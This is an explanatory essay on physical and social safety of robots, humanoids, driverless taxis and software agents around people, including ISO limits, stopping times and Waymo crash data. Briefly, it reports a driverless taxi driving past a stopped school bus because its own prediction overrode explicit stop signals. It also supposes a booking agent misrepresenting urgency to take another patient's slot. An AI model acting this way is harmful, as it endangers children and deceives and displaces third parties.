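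Suppose a robot's hand is 60 centimetres from a table edge where two objects stand 20 centimetres apart, a green one slightly to the right of the hand and a red one slightly to the left. The robot's goal is the green one. A straight reach is the predictable movement, but at first it looks much like a reach for the red object. If the hand swings to the right first, the goal is clear sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the onlooker as someone who expects efficient movement. If efficiency means a short path, and the two goals are equally likely at first, a simplified version of their formula is

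$$P(G\mid \text{path so far})\propto e^{-kD_G}$$

*D<sub>G</sub>* is the detour the hand would have made if *G* were its goal. It equals the distance covered so far plus the remaining distance to *G*, minus the direct distance from the start to *G*. The constant *k* determines how strongly the onlooker expects short paths. The table gives the results after the hand has moved 20 centimetres, with *k* at 0.5 per centimetre.

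| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Detour if the goal is green | 0 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Detour if the goal is red | 1.6 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Onlooker's probability for green | 69% | 90% |

The more legible movement is less than 2 centimetres longer, but the onlooker is much more certain of the goal a third of the way through.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Participants who had to stop the video once they knew the goal did better with the legible movements, averaging 6.75 for speed and accuracy compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. Others rated how well each movement matched their expectations, and the straight reach was rated higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, each expected something different.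 One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time.

The effects were small, and more exaggeration didn't always help. In a second study with 297 usable responses, legibility improved as the dot's path curved more, then levelled off. In a follow-up, people watching the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than those watching a moderate curve, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

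A car can show that it is yielding by braking early. A car at 50 km/h that has 40 metres to stop could wait until 24 metres remain and then brake at 4 m/s². If it instead brakes at 2.4 m/s² immediately, it shows its intention 1.2 seconds sooner and has slowed to 40 km/h by the time it would otherwise have started braking. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) presents human data in which, for a given approach speed, pedestrians started to cross sooner when the car braked earlier and stopped farther away.

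In a cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that people couldn't tell whether a robot that had stopped completely was waiting for them or switched off. Their cooperative robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, which made its purpose easier to guess.

Early braking also shows anyone who wants to take advantage of the car that it is giving way. That drawback is worth accepting, because the alternative is to leave every pedestrian unsure what the car will do. But the car's motion only makes its intentions clear to people who are watching. A man looking at his phone won't see it slow down until he looks up, and a blind pedestrian can only try to hear it.

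### Lights and displays

Many developers have tried to replace a driver's gestures with external displays, such as light bands, symbols, text or projections on the road. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that these displays help especially when a vehicle is moving slowly or its intention is unclear. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), some participants thought a yielding vehicle was broken. Projecting the vehicle's intended path on the ground increased trust, but people had trouble interpreting the projections quickly when there were several vehicles and they changed their behavior.

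People like displays, but displays may also make them less cautious. In a survey for *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), about 80% of respondents felt safer around a driverless vehicle with a display than one without. The share who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% without a display to 8.5% with one.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a display is wrong. Participants aged 18 to 35 stood in a room-sized simulator while an automated car approached at 30 mph (48 km/h). The researchers had told them that a pulsing light band meant the car was yielding, and for 36 trials this was true. In the next trial, the light came on but the car didn't slow down. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car went past, and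 it would have hit some of them.

The light had come on either a second before the car began braking or a second after, depending on the group. The timing made no difference at the first failure. After 12 more normal trials, the light was wrong again, and five people, all from the group with the later light, were on the road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the others had learned to wait for signs of braking, but they want to see the result replicated.

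A display can mislead people even when it works correctly. For example, a car may signal to one pedestrian while another, closer one assumes the message is for her. Designers can reduce this risk by having the car signal only after it has begun to brake, and by making sure it can also stop for anyone else who might respond.

Displays also work only if people see and understand them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had to brighten their light band after some people in pilot tests missed it, and they warn that pedestrians without instructions might overlook such lights in real traffic. A toddler won't know what a pulsing band means, and someone with dementia may forget. A blind pedestrian needs sound, but on a busy street she may not be able to tell which car a message comes from or whether it is meant for her. If she steps out in response to another car's message to cross, the approaching car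 still has to stop.

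## Robots within reach of people's bodies

While a self-driving car can do its job without touching pedestrians, a robot that washes or lifts a patient has to touch her, and one that passes parts to a factory worker will sometimes bump him by accident. Safety around people this close therefore depends on how far away the robot stays when it has no reason to touch them, and on how fast it moves and how hard it presses when it touches them.

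The most detailed rules come from factories. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added rules for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of these rules (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, and even a gentle arm is unsafe if it is holding a knife.

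### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone comes nearer than a protective distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*S<sub>h</sub>* is how far the person can travel before the robot has stopped. *S<sub>r</sub>* is how far the robot travels during its response time ρ, and *S<sub>s</sub>* is how far it travels while braking. *C* is how far a hand or other body part can intrude before the sensors detect it. *Z<sub>d</sub>* and *Z<sub>r</sub>* cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the robot doesn't measure the person's speed, the default is to assume they are walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace.

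Suppose an arm has a response time ρ of 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The last three terms are assumed values.

| | Arm moving at 1 m/s | Arm moving at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel at 1.6 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Position errors | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
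| **Protective distance** | **1.26 m** | **0.74 m** |

Most of the separation distance covers the person's walking, so stopping the robot sooner shortens it more than measuring positions better. The default speed assumed for the person matters just as much. A child running at 10 km/h would need 1.85 metres from the faster arm. With only 1.26 metres, she could reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.5 m/s.

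Published examples can understate how far a robot should stay from a person. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 23.6 centimetres, before adding the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and stops in a tenth of a second. The calculation uses a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 44.

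In the table's example, even an arm that barely moves must stay 32 centimetres from a person. Speed and separation monitoring therefore can't be used for a robot whose task is to touch someone.

### Limiting force

The alternative, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how hard it may be. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* states that under ISO/TS 15066, unintended contact must not exceed the onset of pain or cause even slight injury. The specification lists limits for 29 places on the body. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard keeps these values in an informative (non-binding) annex, whereas the formula for the protective distance is now binding. Integrators, the companies that install robots, must also measure the forces and pressures of contact.

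The standard separates a passing blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, where it is trapped. The difference affects how fast a robot may move. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, the spring absorbs the energy of the approach, and the highest speed that keeps the force below *F*<sub>max</sub> is

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

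where *m<sub>R</sub>* is the moving mass of the robot and *m<sub>H</sub>* that of the body part.

A robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kg, a force limit of 100 newtons and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre may move at up to 0.46 m/s where it could hit a 3 kg human arm that is free to recoil. If the human arm is against a bed rail, it can't recoil, and the limit falls to 0.28 m/s. For someone who can tolerate only half the force, both limits halve.

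Pressure needs a limit separate from the limit on force. Fifty newtons spread over 10 square centimetres is a light push, but the same force on an edge of half a square centimetre produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is painful on most of the body. The standard therefore lists rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings among the ways to reduce the risk.

### Whose pain the limits describe

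Some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study of 100 people. Later studies have also been small, and several recruited only men. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) used a purpose-built collision machine to test 90 Korean men three times at each of 15 places on the body.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports pain thresholds for 40 men at all 29 places. The average force at which pain began ranged from 23.7 newtons at the most sensitive place to 106.9 newtons at the least sensitive, and these averages were below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. Thresholds also varied widely between the men. At the most sensitive place, the standard deviation was 16.7 newtons, so a man one standard deviation below the average would begin to feel pain at 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram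 object.

These results don't prove that the limits are too high, because the shape of the contact and how the force builds up also matter. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of 37 people, found that results varied considerably between studies for this reason. It used the 75th percentile of its participants' pain thresholds as the representative value. This choice is incautious, because three-quarters of the participants would already have felt pain at that force.

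Using pain as a limit protects people only if they feel pain before they are injured. Park and colleagues explicitly assume this, which is reasonable for healthy adults. The assumption can fail for an old woman whose skin tears easily, or a man with nerve damage who feels nothing while a gripper bruises his foot. Brittle bones can break under a load that healthy bones would withstand. A child's body is smaller, so a gripper that presses on an adult's upper arm may press on a child's ribs.

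Participants in the study of 37 people had to indicate when they felt pain, so the method excludes the people who most need protection. An infant can't follow that instruction, and someone with advanced dementia may not be able to either. Researchers would need other evidence to set limits for them, such as injury records or tests on physical models of the body. Until they have it, a designer can apply a large safety factor to the adult values, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

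### People who cannot pull away or object

A worker who feels a robot pressing on his hand pulls away or shouts, which often ends the contact before it does harm. A sedated patient can't react this way, so the robot may keep pressing for minutes, and pressure that is harmless for a second can damage skin if it continues. A care robot therefore needs a limit on how long it presses as well as how hard.

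The robot also needs a substitute for the patient's answer. Posture is the easiest to observe, but a woman with dementia who leans towards the robot may be welcoming it or losing her balance. An infant may arch his back because the robot is holding him badly or because his stomach hurts. Moving in a way that makes the robot's purpose obvious helps only if the patient is watching and understands the movement.

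Resistance is more informative because the robot can sense it through its joints. If a patient pushes against the robot arm that is turning her, she may be refusing, she may have a stiff shoulder, or a tube may have caught on the bed. The robot should stop in all these cases, so it doesn't need to identify the cause first.

Muscle tension can mislead a robot about what a patient wants or feels. After a stroke, spasticity can stiffen a patient's arm regardless of what she wants, especially if the robot moves it quickly. A muscle relaxant leaves the arm limp even if she is in pain.

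Suppose a robot estimates a 30% chance that a patient objects to being turned. If patients who object stiffen 80% of the time, and others stiffen 40% of the time because of spasticity, stiffening raises the chance that she objects to 46%. If she stays relaxed, it falls to 13%. But if a drug has relaxed her muscles completely, she can't stiffen whether or not she objects, so the chance is still 30%. A robot that doesn't know about the drug would see her limp arm and wrongly lower its estimate to 13%.

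Tension and resistance are therefore better used as reasons to stop than as permission to go on. Permission has to come from elsewhere, such as the patient's earlier wishes or someone with authority to decide for her. A carer's consent is valuable because he knows her history, but he can't feel the robot's grip. He may also be in a hurry, or have agreed to the lift before she began to cry. His consent shouldn't override signs that she objects now, unless leaving her alone would be more dangerous.

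On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, including those that care for children and older people. The user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua news agency report by 周 and 张 (2026). This would protect a user who can answer, but if she can't, the rule would either forbid the contact or leave someone else to confirm it, and she may urgently need a wash or a change of position.

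Stopping can also be harmful. A robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed can't simply switch off. The usual test of passive safety, whether the robot is at rest before contact, is of little use when it is already holding her. The robot needs a fail-safe plan that ends with her supported, usually by lowering her back onto the bed.

### Emergency stops for robots that balance

An emergency stop cuts the power to a factory arm and brings it to rest, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step falls over. The Unitree G1, a widely used Chinese humanoid, is about 1.3 metres tall. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at roughly 6 m/s, more than ten times the speeds in the force-limiting example above.

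Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". Engineers can certify the switches that cut power to an ordinary machine because they know how often those switches fail. A humanoid has to keep balancing after it stops, so its safety depends on software whose failure rate nobody has established. Braking too hard can topple the robot, and if a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first.

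Ding and colleagues put a G1 robot in a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. In 12 trials they interrupted its wireless connection, and each time it came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They give a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, but this seems to assume the ordinary wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the longest delay the system tolerates, 192 milliseconds, their figures add up to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards her.

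Some states are too unstable for a safe stop, so the robot needs to recognize them in advance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops from many moments in a task and trained a neural network to predict which would succeed. On recordings from a real G1 robot, the network identified 94.1% of the moments when stopping would be unsafe but only 70.0% of those when it would be safe, so it would often have interrupted the robot needlessly.

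With a stricter threshold, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation. Sun and colleagues are too generous in arguing that this level of reliability satisfies SIL 2, an industrial safety rating, because the figure depends on the simulated conditions. When the floor had more grip than usual, detection fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it braked, so it could tip over their edges, a kind of fall the monitor hadn't been trained on. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, later wrote that such a method can't by itself support certification.

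In most of the unsafe stops in the simulations, the robot kept its feet still and hit something with its upper body rather than falling. This happened because the stop ends with both arms raised and the stopping program doesn't account for the robot's surroundings. An emergency stop could therefore make the robot hit a person at arm's length.

When a humanoid robot is told to stop, a controlled fall is sometimes better than trying to stay upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a program that chooses between the two. In simulation, attempts to stop succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting states. A controlled fall may limit damage to the robot, but it is safe for people only if nobody is where the robot lands, and a toddler beside it can't be expected to get out of the way.

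### Humanoids among the public

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoid robots (above 140 centimetres) in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most current uses are specialized, and many still need a remote human operator.

Smaller humanoids have already hurt children. In 2026, a kindergarten boy leaned in close to a G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, and its spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that he crouched in pain but was apparently not seriously injured. Lim also reports that in March another G1 had injured a child with a swinging arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, close to the average force at which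 an adult man begins to feel pain in the least sensitive part of his body.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". That may well be true, which makes the case worse, because the intended behavior then included kicking without checking who was there. An emergency stop would probably have come too late, because a robot in the middle of a kick is standing on one leg. Given the stopping times Ding and colleagues measured, the crowd needed to be about 2 metres beyond the reach of the kick, or behind a barrier.

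No international standard yet covers this situation well. Most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without power, according to an IEEE report on humanoids (2025). ISO 25785-1, the first standard written for industrial robots that must actively balance, was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. ISO states that the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have covered the amusement park.

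ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, including those in homes, covers physical contact but excludes medical uses, which fall under separate rules for medical devices. A humanoid that helps a frail man out of bed could injure him just as easily whether its maker sells it as a household helper or a medical device, yet different rules could apply. A revision of the 2014 edition reached the final-draft stage in July 2025 and was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

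## What the record of driverless taxis shows

Driverless taxis have driven far enough for researchers to calculate how often they hurt people, but humanoid robots have spent too little time among the public for a similar calculation. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

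### Injury rates

Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts a crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the taxi, whoever was at fault. In the table, the counts for all injuries and for serious injuries are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% confidence intervals assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human figures are exact.

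| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

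Even at the least favorable end of the interval, Waymo's cars had less than a sixth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers would have had. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. One likely reason is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison for the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). According to Human Progress, the paper found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. So the reductions have held up as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

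Insurance claims give a similar result without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent car models.

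Waymo was involved in all of these studies, though it publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the main calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that reports crashes to NHTSA. It compares only the mix of crash types, which can't show whether crashes are rarer overall, but finds the mix consistent with Waymo's rates.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

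Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and estimates of annual mileage for the counties where the taxis drive. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because the taxis had few freeway miles. They then gave more weight to the neighborhoods where the taxis drive most, since crash rates vary widely within a city.

The last step corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police by multiplying the recorded number by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% for all injury crashes and 89% for those with pedestrians, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The researchers couldn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

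The baseline describes the average driver, so it is the right comparison for judging whether the taxis reduce injuries on today's streets. It doesn't show whether the taxis drive as well as the "careful and competent" driver in the UN and British rules. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

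*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatality rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage, too few for a useful comparison.

If the rate for human drivers is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, a company needs 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It needs 380 million miles if there has been one death and 500 million if there have been two. Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths. Even then, the national rate would be a poor baseline, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says that it doesn't have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

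Waymo has driven less than 1% of the thirty billion miles needed to test the much stricter target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set.

All these figures also combine many software versions, so a new version can introduce a fault that hardly changes the total, as one did in the summer of 2025.

### The stopped school bus

When an American school bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm from the side of the bus. Other drivers must then stop and stay stopped. A six-year-old getting off the bus can't tell them whether she is about to cross, so the bus driver signals for her. Other drivers don't have to predict what she will do, because they must wait either way.

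On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

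Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10. Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

The car acted on its prediction of what the bus driver wanted instead of on her explicit signals. Prediction is useful when a person can't signal, but here the driver had already signalled for the children. The updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped for its lights and stop arm.

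Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, so collision records alone would not have revealed the problem. Waymo had deployed the August release widely in mid-September, and at two million miles a week its cars drove roughly 18 million miles before the update was complete.

After recording 19 violations, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Austin's school police said Waymo refused to halt operations while the problem remained unsolved, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped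 school buses* reports that the district had issued a 20th citation by December 1, although Waymo had said the problem was fixed.

Waymo's refusal to pause service can be defended in part, because human drivers would have made many of the same trips, and they have more injury crashes per mile and also pass stopped school buses. But pausing for a few hours on school days would have caused little disruption and removed a known hazard to children while Waymo tested its fix.

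### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after the update. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

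This was a different fault from the one in the recall. The car had correctly stopped, and a human error led it to drive on. Waiting while unsure would have delayed the empty taxi by perhaps a minute, whereas driving on risked hitting a child. In a safer design, the car would treat the assistant's "No" as one piece of evidence and stay stopped as long as its cameras might be showing an extended stop arm.

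### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the notice, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of those NHTSA identified after November 17, 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential.

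The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the eleven and a half months after it. Then 60% would have happened after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. Even so, a lower rate wouldn't make the update adequate, because a car has to stop for every school bus.

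Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favored further talks on how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and someone issues a ticket.

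Waymo's cars have disregarded other official signals besides school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Days earlier, California had barred the taxis from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three taxis had driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

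### The toddler in the crosswalk

On August 28, 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk. A Waymo taxi didn't hurt her, but her father thinks she came close to being killed. Maxwell reports that he saw the taxi pull away from a stop sign just as she stumbled. He ran forward and pushed her stroller between her and the taxi, which stopped about 4 metres away. The taxi was signalling that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop.

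Waymo says the taxi had detected both of them and had already stopped before he moved the stroller. In both accounts the taxi didn't reach her, but they differ on why. If the father is right about the order of events, his daughter's safety may have depended on him, but if Waymo is right, he took an unnecessary risk.

Waymo's account is physically plausible. With the response time and braking used for the earlier stopping distances, a car travelling at 16 km/h can stop within 4 metres, and a car that has just left a stop sign is probably moving more slowly. But this assumes that the car has detected a small child lying on the ground, and the father had no way to check that in the second or two he had to decide whether to trust the car.

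Waymo treats the safety margin as the distance between the car and the child, but for the father it also includes enough time to see that the car is stopping. If the taxi had stayed at the stop sign until the family reached the sidewalk, it would have provided both, with a delay of a few seconds.

### Pulling over with someone underneath

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her along the road. Maxwell recalls that California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

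Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision, because another driver may run into a car stopped in a traffic lane. For the same reason, Pek and colleagues don't let their fail-safe plans end in an intersection. But the default assumes that the car can move without hurting anyone. Once the woman was under the taxi, the safest thing it could do was stay still.

The taxi's software did not account for the woman still being there. A program that tracks only the people its sensors can detect may drop someone from its list when she disappears beneath the bumper, but a person who vanishes at the moment of impact is far more likely to be under the car than to have left. If the program had kept her on the list, even a simple reachable set would have prevented the second movement, because an injured woman under a car can hardly move and the taxi could not have driven forward without hitting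 her.

RSS and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability offer little help once a car has hit someone, because neither specifies what the car should do next. The car needs a separate rule for what to do after an impact, such as staying still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. With that rule, the car would sometimes block a lane after hitting a cardboard box, but that is much less harmful than dragging a person. A remote assistant could shorten the wait only if the cameras showed the space under the car.

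### What crash rates leave out

A crash rate would show little of what went wrong in the Cruise collision. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. If the first impact had already injured the woman seriously, the crash would count the same whether or not the taxi then dragged her.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. In August 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in Denver suddenly stopped in the middle of the street, and three human-driven vehicles behind it crashed. According to Maxwell, police found that the taxi was not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. If none of the three vehicles touched the taxi, the comparison leaves this crash out. The crash closely resembles the chain-reaction crash that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used as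 an objection to RSS.

The figures also reveal little about hazards on faster roads, because the comparison covers only surface streets. According to another NHTSA recall notice from 2026, Waymo's cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Regulators learned about this fault, and about the problem with school buses, from individual incidents rather than a rise in crashes.

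Waymo's taxis can also cause harm that its crash rate doesn't include. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, about 15 a day, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). A taxi parked across a dropped curb can force a wheelchair user into the road, where another car could hit them. A taxi that stops in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance, and the patient could die on the way to hospital.

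Near misses are far more common than injuries, so they reveal a fault sooner. Companies could count how often a pedestrian has to jump back or a taxi stops within a few metres of a child. They would still need to ask pedestrians and parents how frightened they were, because sensors can't measure that.

The injury figures also put all pedestrians in one group. At least one of the seven crashes, the collision in Santa Monica, involved a child, but seven are too few to divide by age or disability. The taxis could be much safer than human drivers for pedestrians in general and only slightly safer for toddlers or blind people. To find out, researchers would need to know how often human drivers injure people in each group on the same streets, and the taxis would need to drive many more miles.

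## How a software agent can count its effects on people outside the task

A software agent can harm a person's interests, such as her place in a queue, her files, her money or her privacy, without her ever learning that it acted, whereas someone hit by a taxi knows what happened. The agent also cannot avoid harming people by keeping a physical distance from them, as a taxi can.

Suppose a man with a sore knee tells a software agent on Monday to get him the earliest appointment at a clinic. The first of four free slots is on Friday, and the agent could book it. It could also hold all four while he checks his diary, but other patients who called would then find the week full. Or it could describe the knee as urgent, and the clinic would give him another patient's Tuesday slot and postpone her appointment by a week. These effects on other patients are side effects, because his instruction neither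 asks for them nor rules them out.

### Adding other people to the objective

One remedy is to reward the agent partly for how well other people can do after it has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, change the agent's reward to

$$r_{value}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\[4pt] \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the task}\end{cases}$$

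Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the agent's original reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s'*. Each *V* is a guess at how much future reward someone else can still obtain from *s'*, and *P*(*V*) is the probability of that guess. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> weight the agent's own task and other people, respectively. The agent doesn't need to know who the other people are, so this method suits a booking agent that can't see the clinic's patient list.

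Moving the woman shortens the man's wait by three days and lengthens hers by seven. If each day of waiting counts as a loss of 1, and α<sub>1</sub> and γ are both 1, the agent moves her only if 3 is more than 7α<sub>2</sub>, so it won't move her if α<sub>2</sub> is above 0.43.

When an action affects several people, the result depends on how the agent combines their interests. Suppose the agent can get the man the same slot in three ways, and the waits of two other patients depend on which way it chooses. The best value in each column is in bold.

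| | Woman's wait | Other man's wait | Average | Longest | Average, ignoring improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave their bookings alone | 2 days | 10 days | 6 | 10 | **6** |
| Even out their waits | 5 days | 5 days | 5 | **5** | 7.5 |
| Move him ahead of her | 7 days | 1 day | **4** | 7 | 8.5 |

Alamdari and colleagues propose all three criteria, and each selects a different plan here. The average lets one patient's gain offset another's loss. The worst case protects whoever might do worst, but a tiny chance that someone is critically ill can then determine the choice of plan. A variant of this criterion first averages over each person's possible interests and then considers whoever is worst off. Ignoring improvements gives the agent no reason to help anyone, but it comes closest to "do no harm". *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024),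 by the same researchers, adds a compromise that gives more weight to people with worse prospects.

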